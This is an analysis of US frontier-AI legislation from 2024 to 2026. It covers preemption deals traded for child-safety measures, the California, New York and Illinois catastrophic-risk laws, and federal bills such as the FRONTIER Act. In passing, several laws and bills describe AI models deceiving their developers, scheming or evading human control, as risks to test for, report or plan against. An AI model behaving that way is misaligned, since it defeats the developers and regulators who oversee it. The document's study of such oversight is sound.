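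None of these provisions appears in the March section-by-section summary. The main frontier measure left, the Energy Department's evaluation program, is a strong one. Developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part and hand over information on request, and they couldn't deploy a system until they had complied. However, the summary lists no express power for the department to reject a complying developer's model if it does badly in the evaluation.

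Brenda Leong, an AI lawyer, thought officials might demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. She told Duball, in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, that no American regulator, even in defense or pharmaceuticals, has required a company to hand over all its intellectual property in order to operate. Yet the provision got little publicity. The Office of Senator Blackburn listed the program under "Protecting Communities", below rules on jobs and electricity bills, and left out the ban on deploying a system before its developer complied.

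Between December and March, the catastrophic-risk protocols were dropped, along with the override of state catastrophic-risk laws. Leong expected states' transparency requirements and other AI rules to largely survive the March draft, so the change left frontier developers with fewer federal duties but probably more state ones. The child-safety measures did not newly displace the protocols, because the December outline had already included both.

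### The June 2026 offer

In June 2026 the White House offered to support several of Blackburn's priorities if Congress overrode some state AI laws. Her office listed the NO FAKES Act, age verification requirements and the Senate version of KOSA, which includes a duty of care, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026). Two of these were among the laws she had wanted a year earlier.

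The Energy Department's evaluation program wasn't among the measures her office listed. That list may have been incomplete, since negotiators hadn't finished the text. The week before, Trump had also signed an order on voluntary testing of frontier models, which may have made a mandatory program harder to ask for.

The White House invited comments from both sides of the bargain. It met with RAINN, which works against sexual violence, and with conservative groups such as the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. It also met with companies, reportedly including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* names no organization that works mainly on catastrophic risk.

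It was never clear how many state laws the deal would override. Blackburn's office ruled out "blanket" preemption, and *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats*, in The Daily Signal, cites two sources who described the preemption as narrow. Conservative family groups pushed for more child-safety bills in the package, including the GUARD Act. The James Madison Institute, which supports preemption, thought the deal already conceded too much. It called a deal on these terms "a Pyrrhic victory" because the child-safety bills would restrict speech online.

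By late June the talks were in trouble. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that White House officials disagreed about how much state law to override, that the House and Senate versions of KOSA were far apart, and that child-safety groups disliked preempting state laws. Richard Blumenthal, KOSA's main Democratic sponsor, said preemption "should not be a part of it, period." Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* reported that Cantwell saw no need to tie children's safety to "bad AI policy." The offer had produced no law by early December.

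| Proposal | State child-safety laws | State catastrophic-risk laws | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | General laws survive if they don't unduly burden AI | No exemption from the five-year ban | Senate removed the whole section |
| Blackburn's outline, December 2025 | General laws survive | Federal protocols replace them | Blackburn revised it in March |
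| Executive order, December 2025 | Exempt from the proposed override | No exemption | Led to the March framework |
| White House framework, March 2026 | General laws survive | States can't regulate AI development | Not enacted |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | States can go further than KOSA | Probably survive | Not enacted |
| White House offer, June 2026 | Some survive; details unsettled | Unsettled | No deal enacted |

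### Is child safety the price of preemption or the obstacle to it?

These proposals suggest that supporters of preemption have to make concessions on child safety to remove other state rules. They know they need votes from people who care about children, so they exempt children's laws or offer new ones. They have much less reason to offer anything on catastrophic risk, because few legislators would hold up a bill over it. If the June deal had passed, it might have overridden laws like SB 53 in exchange for age checks and a duty of care toward teenagers.

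Child safety also appears to be the main obstacle to preemption. Congress hasn't overridden state AI laws, and people worried about children helped stop it from doing so in 2025 and again in 2026. Their opposition has also benefited state catastrophic-risk laws, which preemption's supporters rarely try to protect.

The White House has to offer child-safety advocates something because they can block the deal. Anton Leicht expects child-safety groups to refuse any deal that trades preemption for narrow AI safety rules, but they might still accept one that gave them KOSA and gave up a law about frontier models. Blackburn, at least, had said she could accept preemption once Congress had passed her bills.

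Some of the groups' resistance may come from distrust of exemptions. A children's group that expects companies to challenge every state chatbot law as an "undue burden" has good reason to oppose the whole bill. If Cruz had offered a plain exemption for all child-safety laws, the group might have accepted the deal, and defenders of state frontier laws would have lost a powerful ally. Organizations that want to protect SB 53 therefore benefit from the vague drafting that worries children's advocates, but they could lose that advantage if the next draft is clearer.

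Preemption could also be traded for rules on catastrophic risk. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September 2026 that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. This is closer to the trade Leicht favors, and it suggests that concern about frontier models had gained some bargaining power of its own since June. If Congress passed the bill, the federal rule on dangerous models might be stronger than the state rules it replaced.

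### Competition for time

A popular bill can also displace another just by taking up time. In June, Axios concluded from the White House talks that a bipartisan House bill on frontier AI, the Great American AI Act, was no longer the bill most likely to carry AI policy through that Congress. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released the draft days earlier. It would override state laws on model development for three years and require large frontier developers to plan for risks before releasing models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

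This is the clearest reported case of a child-safety bargain overtaking a frontier bill. But groups that wanted states to remain free to regulate had objected to the frontier bill, and Zweifel-Keegan described the response to it as tepid. The child-safety talks may have taken attention from a bill that would have struggled anyway.

Negotiating time was probably scarcer than time on the House floor. The House passed the KIDS Act under its fast-track procedure, but the negotiations before the vote took far longer. Brett Guthrie, who led them, also wanted to pass AI preemption, so the same few members and staff of House Energy and Commerce had to work on both.

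Senate floor time is harder to get. Even after the Senate votes to end debate, opponents can delay a final vote by up to 30 hours. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, supported action on AI but saw little room for it in the 2026 calendar. John Thune, the majority leader, added a separate obstacle, which was that many senators worried about trampling states' rights.

Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill saves time, but these bills have limited room. While Blackburn negotiated with the White House, Chuck Grassley and Richard Durbin filed their own child-safety measures as amendments to the defense bill. According to Axios, this could complicate her deal, so child-safety proposals were competing with each other as well as with bills on frontier AI.

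By September, the bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety were the most likely route to AI legislation that year, though negotiators still disagreed about how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). The children's bills had therefore not pushed frontier safety off the agenda permanently, but they may have delayed it by a few months, which could still be enough to stop a bill from passing in an election year.

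## State laws that name catastrophic risk

The frontier AI laws that Congress has considered overriding come from California, New York and Illinois. All three descend from a much stronger California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Sponsors presented all four bills as protection against catastrophe, so the framing stayed roughly constant while the provisions changed. This makes it easier to see which provisions governors would accept.

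### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047; California Legislature, 2024) would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their AI models from causing "critical harm". It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill's main examples of critical harm were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

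Before training a model, developers would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model they controlled. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and they could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to identify the customers who might be training such models.

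California's attorney general could have sued before anyone was hurt if a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $1 billion, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, presumably including one to stop a release.

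SB 1047 contained some version of all eight safety measures, although state officials wouldn't have tested models themselves. The Senate approved an earlier version 32 to 1, and the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. So a bill that openly addressed catastrophe and set extensive requirements did get through a legislature, but the governor vetoed it.

### What the three enacted laws require

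Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July.

The table compares them, using the amended version of RAISE. In all four bills the attorney general enforces the safety duties.

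| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for staff who handle safety risks | No | Yes, for staff who handle safety risks |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
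| Duty of care | Yes | No | No | No |
| Power to block a model | Ban on unreasonably risky releases, enforced in court | No | No | No |
| Computing controls | Identity checks on large customers | No | No | No |
| Government testing and security standards | Security required, no government testing | Developers describe their own security | Same as California | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

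The enacted laws keep the threshold of 10^26 operations but drop the $100 million threshold for training cost. Most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that cutoff, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

The definitions of catastrophic risk in these laws are "virtually identical", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each covers a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

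Companies must report fewer incidents under the three laws than they would have under SB 1047. That bill would have required them to report the escape or theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under the three laws, they must report theft only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a company's best model without the company having to report it. The only category of reportable incident that doesn't require harm covers certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer.

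The laws also require a large developer to explain in its framework how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. About every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of those risks. The child-safety and competition laws enacted so far have no comparable requirements.

New York and Illinois added a requirement that is a little like a license. To operate a frontier model in either state, a large developer must file a statement naming its owners and a contact for officials, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. But neither law makes the filing depend on whether the model is safe.

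### What disappeared and what came back

SB 53 replaced a developer's duty to be careful with a duty to write, publish and follow a framework. California can fine a developer for breaking the commitments in its framework, but the legislature didn't specify how good those commitments had to be. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mentions "due care" only in its nonbinding opening findings, where the legislature says that collective safety will depend partly on it.

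California legislators dropped the shutdown requirement in two steps. In July 2025, an Assembly committee amended SB 53 to make developers disclose whether they could shut a model down. The committee stressed in its analysis that, unlike SB 1047, the bill did not "mandate that a developer maintain the technical ability" to do so. The final law doesn't require even the disclosure. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in the summer of 2025.

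SB 53 does not require audits. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but a developer could presumably answer that it uses them very little. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 a "weaker sequel". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) judged it "foundational but limited" and asked whether a law centered on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk.

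RAISE lost its strongest provisions after the legislature passed it. The original version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul's memo objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She called the changes she had negotiated "certain clarifications", according to the firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

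New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, repealed the original article and replaced it with one that closely follows California's law, in many places word for word. The new article drops the ban on risky releases. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final law also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and set up an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, so regulators might strengthen the law without new legislation.

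The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* brings back audits, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor whatever materials the audit reasonably requires, though it may ban copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

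These audits are narrower than the ones in SB 1047 because Illinois requires less of developers. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to consider whether the developer took reasonable care, while an auditor in Illinois mostly checks whether the developer has a framework covering the listed topics and has followed it. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, acknowledged that a company could do everything its framework promised "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world."

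### How the governors described the danger

Newsom accepted SB 1047's premise when he vetoed it. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and explicitly disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill targeted only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", that it ignored how people used the models, and that it wasn't based on enough evidence.

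A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold. If covering only the biggest models creates a false sense of security, SB 53 does too. Adaptability to changing technology can't explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other, because SB 1047 would have had a state agency update its thresholds every year. Wiener had complained about the veto's reasoning in a California Senate press release, saying that Newsom thought SB 1047 "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

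The announcement of SB 53 reads quite differently from the veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) never uses the word "catastrophic". It describes the law as "carefully designed to enhance online safety", a phrase people more often use about children's bills. A section headed "California's AI dominance" notes that the state is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies, a figure Newsom had also used in his veto message.

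This is a kind of competition argument, but it differs from the one made in Congress because California's rivals here are mostly other states. The release compares California's share of AI job postings with those of Texas and New York. Newsom also wanted others to copy the law. In his signing statement, he spoke of shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

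Under "Innovation", the release listed CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups. It gave people with little interest in catastrophic risk a reason to support the bill. Economic Security California Action, one of SB 53's sponsors, said in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) that the law would "democratize access to the computing power used for artificial intelligence". The University of California, where the cluster might be built, also supported the bill. So far the law provides only for a design, which a 14-member consortium must deliver by January 2027 before dissolving, and even that depends on the legislature providing money.

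Pritzker also called Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The bill's sponsors spoke more directly about the risks. Representative Daniel Didech argued that the harms were no longer theoretical, citing what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack that used AI against a water utility. At the bill signing, Senator Mary Edly-Allen gave a fair description of misalignment when she said that an AI taught to fish "might just empty the whole river trying to figure out how."

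### Why SB 53 succeeded where SB 1047 failed

The simplest explanation is that SB 53 required much less. Its supporters told legislators in a letter, quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), that its requirements for large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

New York provides the best evidence for this explanation. The bill's text changed between June 2025 and March 2026, while its name, its subject and the governor stayed the same. The legislature, where better messaging might have helped, had already passed the bill. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes Hochul's signature as conditional on the amendments.

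The expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto probably mattered too. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, led the group that wrote it. The final version, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, reporting of serious incidents and stronger whistleblower protection. Wiener rewrote SB 53 around those recommendations the next month. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report "perhaps gave the green light". Newsom had asked for more evidence, so it would have been awkward for him to veto a bill based on his own experts' recommendations.

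The report also found growing evidence for risks including "loss of control", which gave legislators a respectable source for a claim that opponents often call science fiction. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because it didn't endorse any bill and New York's legislature passed RAISE in the same month it came out. It influenced New York and Illinois later, through the California text that both states copied.

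Industry's position also changed, but only in part. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs once legislators had made some of the changes it wanted, and it later endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Trade groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed SB 53, and another, the Chamber of Progress, complained about "highly abstract risks, such as the evasion of human control". Framing a bill around catastrophic risk invites this kind of attack on its premise.

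By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, including its audit requirement. OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that it would prefer federal rules but that matching laws in large states could create "a de facto national direction of travel". TechNet objected unsuccessfully that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The developers' support may be a result of the milder text rather than a separate reason for enactment, since they gave it after the duty of care was dropped. But they supported the Illinois bill even though it required more than California did, so they don't seem to have insisted on the weakest version available.

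New wording is the least convincing explanation for why SB 53 was signed after SB 1047 was vetoed. SB 53's title emphasizes transparency, but SB 1047 was already called the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and it already included CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. The two bills open with almost the same praise of California's AI industry. Where the binding text changed, it became more explicit about the danger, because SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk and SB 1047 did not. The softer language appeared mainly in the governor's publicity, after the legislature had voted.

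The evidence here partly supports each of the four views. Nate Soares wanted bills that name the danger and ask for strong rules, and SB 53 names the danger but doesn't ask for strong rules. The votes on SB 1047 show that legislators will pass a bill that does both, which supports his view more than the later laws do. Skeptics can point out that negotiations with two governors removed the strong provisions but left the framing unchanged. I think the skeptics' account fits the text better, but they have more trouble explaining why the laws mention loss of control at all, since no powerful interest was asking for that.

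People who favor starting with protections for children can claim some of the credit for California's SB 53. Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute supported the bill. A coalition of more than 20 groups, many focused on young people, told Newsom that similar guardrails on early social media could have left children "living in a safer, healthier world", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. But Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before he decided on the chatbot bills SB 243 and AB 1064, so California didn't need a children's chatbot law first, although Max Tegmark's plan suggests it would.

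California's Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, before Wiener added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, so the Assembly's 45 to 7 vote in September, on nearly the final text, is more informative. In Illinois, the Senate voted 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois bill included the audits at both votes.

The Illinois bill, SB 315, also had so much support from legislative leaders that it would have passed under almost any description. The Democratic speaker of the House and the Republican leaders of both chambers signed on as sponsors. The bill began in January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech" and sat idle for more than a year. Edly-Allen filed her first amendment to it on May 11, 2026, and both chambers had passed it by May 27.

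### The bills that didn't become law

Legislators in at least five states have introduced bills of this kind. California, New York and Illinois enacted theirs. Michigan's, which would require annual outside audits, has been pending since 2025, and the Utah bill that the White House opposed died in 2026. Three enactments in five states probably overstates the success of the catastrophic-risk frame, since the count likely leaves out bills that never got a hearing and so went unnoticed. The three enactments are also closer to one success that spread than to three independent ones, because New York and Illinois largely adopted text that California had already tested.

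The Utah bill used two frames. It would have required frontier developers to publish plans for protecting both children and the public. President Trump's December order had exempted state child-safety protections from the proposed override, but the White House attacked the Utah bill two months later. Adding child protection to a frontier bill evidently wasn't enough to get it the same treatment.

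Didech tried the same combination in Illinois. His *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* covered both frontier developers and large chatbot providers, and it included whistleblower protection and audits. He later steered SB 315, which has no provisions on children, through the House. The two bills allow an unusually close to direct comparison because they had the same sponsor, the same legislature and much the same safety measures. The comparison is imperfect because the combined bill also regulated more companies and SB 315 had the leaders' support.

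Counting every failed frontier bill in Illinois as a defeat for the catastrophic-risk frame would be misleading. Legislators introduced at least five such bills in that session, and SB 315 seems to be the only one that became law. But one of the others, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), had nearly the same name and contents as SB 315. The Senate sent it back to committee the day after passing SB 315, presumably because it was no longer needed. Another contained findings copied from SB 53.

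The fifth bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers from lawsuits. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not have been liable for critical harms its model caused, unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. A company that was merely careless could have used those documents as a defense against the victims. Section 230 came out of a debate about protecting children, and this bill shows that a debate about catastrophe could also produce a liability shield. The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, later became a chief cosponsor of SB 315, which leaves people's existing rights to sue unchanged.

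## Federal bills on frontier AI from 2024 to 2026

By early December 2026 Congress hadn't passed a frontier AI law like those in California, New York and Illinois. But its members had written several bills, and the most recent would require much more of developers than the state laws do. The sponsors usually combined two frames, promising to prevent a catastrophe and to keep the United States ahead in AI.

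### Catastrophic-risk duties under a competition title

In December 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department (U.S. Senate, 2024).

Before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to run a test that the office designed and submit the results. The office could then have reviewed the model for up to 90 days and blocked its release if the developer hadn't done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The developer could have asked for a second review and appealed to the commerce secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a blocked model would have risked ten years in prison, and other violations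 could have cost $1 million a day. Developers would also have had to meet security standards against theft, and chip sellers and cloud companies would have had to identify their foreign customers.

The bill barred the office from requiring tests for any other kind of risk. A model that deceived its developers could therefore have passed, unless the deception made a weapon or a cyberattack more likely. The rules on release also did not cover models that a company used only internally. The office could have studied "unforeseen challenges" from AI, but only to report on them to Congress.

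The bill's findings are a better guide to these limits than its competition title. They describe terrorists and hostile governments misusing AI, and they never mention a model acting against its developer's wishes. The title probably doesn't explain the limits, because the sponsors also presented the bill in other ways. The Office of Sen. Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024) stressed keeping American industry "dominant over our foreign adversaries" and promised companies a presumption of approval. But the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* put the danger in the headline, and Americans for Responsible Innovation described the bill as being about existential risk.

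The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee rather than a defense committee, despite the bill's title and King's seat on Armed Services. Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists no further action. That Congress ended two weeks after the bill was introduced, so the bill's failure is little evidence against its framing.

### Two bills from the same two senators

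Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, a month before their GUARD Act on chatbots and children. The first bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing program. A developer that released a system without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would test for loss of control and scheming as well as misuse by foreign adversaries. Marsha Blackburn later included a very similar program in her draft.

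Dario Amodei of Anthropic was asking Congress for less at the time. Biometric Update reported that he wanted developers of powerful models to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release.

The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act in April 2026, while their risk bill has apparently never left the Commerce Committee. The bills differ in what they require as well as in how they are framed, and they went to different committees. Hawley and Blumenthal both sit on Judiciary, which handles criminal law, and the GUARD Act creates crimes. Ted Cruz, who has argued that regulation would help China, chairs Commerce. The child-safety frame may have helped the GUARD Act, but a friendlier committee could have produced the same result.

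### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their 269-page draft in June 2026. Obernolte had supported the failed moratorium on state AI laws, while Trahan wanted stronger oversight of developers. LawAI described the draft as a compromise between the parties that was widely disliked.

A bipartisan discussion draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, including their plans for handling a model that evaded the company's internal oversight. It also included audits, whistleblower protection and fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, Congress would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).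 States could still have regulated how people use AI, but not how companies build it (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). A state could, for example, have kept a chatbot out of its schools but not required the developer to test it for deception.

Both sponsors presented the draft as serving both safety and national leadership. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from emerging risks and ensure that the country "continues to lead the world in AI". Trahan promised accountability "without smothering American innovation".

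That didn't satisfy the main safety groups, which objected to the override of state laws rather than the rhetoric. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group concerned about catastrophic AI, praised the draft for addressing loss of control. But he objected that state laws already did far more for Americans "on issues like child safety and consumer protections".

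LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with a narrower override and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan moved partly in that direction on July 23 by introducing the frontier-safety part of their draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that increase with a company's size.

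| Developer | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

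The audit checks whether a company has followed its framework. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, which goes beyond the audits that Illinois requires.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) considers a company to have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if its model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This standard is less demanding than it first appears, because a developer that expects its model to cure cancer could use it to justify a great deal of danger. The bill also limits the liability of licensed verifiers. If a verifier approved a model that later caused a disaster, victims could sue it for willful misconduct but not for carelessness.

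The bill would let the commerce secretary restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company used it only internally. The process would have several steps:

- The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem.
- A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days, unless the secretary made new findings.
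- The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.
- Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

This would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It could therefore prevent a repeat of June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, at least if officials cited that kind of risk. A developer might prefer a strong new power with rules to export controls, which have very few.

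The July bill would override state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and its summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. Unlike the June draft, it would leave other state laws on AI development alone, but the summary mentions no three-year limit. It expressly preserves laws protecting minors. The preemption bargains made the same distinction between child-safety and catastrophic-risk laws, but this time Congress would replace the state catastrophic-risk laws with mostly stronger federal rules.

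The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act again promised both safety and leadership. Rep. Jay Obernolte said the bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the United States the global leader in AI (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Erin Houchin, another sponsor, said innovation and guardrails were both needed "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

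The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September 9. On September 17, Broadband Breakfast reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee and that none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act almost certainly wasn't one of the eleven. The Science Committee had considered ten AI bills, including the AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act, before Obernolte and Trahan introduced theirs, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had apparently not received a committee vote by early December.

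### Kill switches and a proposed ban

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on the same day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar requirement, but its successor, SB 53, doesn't.

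Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a similar bill that would let companies, rather than the government, control the switch. In September he planned to ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Kennedy said a broader AI bill would certainly be impossible before the midterm elections, and probably also in the "lame duck" weeks before the new Congress took office (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). Kennedy's bill doesn't appear to have passed either.

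Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, proposed the most far-reaching bill in September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). It comes closest to what Nate Soares wants, which is a frank statement of the danger followed by a demand in proportion to it. The bill apparently hasn't advanced, but only a few weeks have passed, during an election season, so this is weak evidence of how well the approach works.

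### The Senate negotiations

The most serious Senate talks involved Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. As of September 14, the negotiators hadn't published a text.

Reuters learned some of the bill's terms from Senate aides and others who knew about the talks, and Stan summarized them. The bill would override state AI laws and place a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Developers could go to federal court if the government blocked a model. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and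 test their models.

Cruz's involvement is surprising because he had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI. He described the talks on a federal duty of care as being about catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, which is close to Romney's version of the problem. An agreement based on that description could easily leave out misalignment.

Child-safety legislation also delayed work on AI in Cruz's committee. He canceled an AI meeting planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. This is more direct evidence of crowding out than most, because Cruz controlled the committee's schedule and gave that reason himself. It doesn't prove that Congress would have passed an AI law without the children's bills. The negotiators still hadn't agreed on a text in September, and Cruz may have welcomed a reason to wait.

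### Stronger bills after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. On November 19, Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) outlined the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act.

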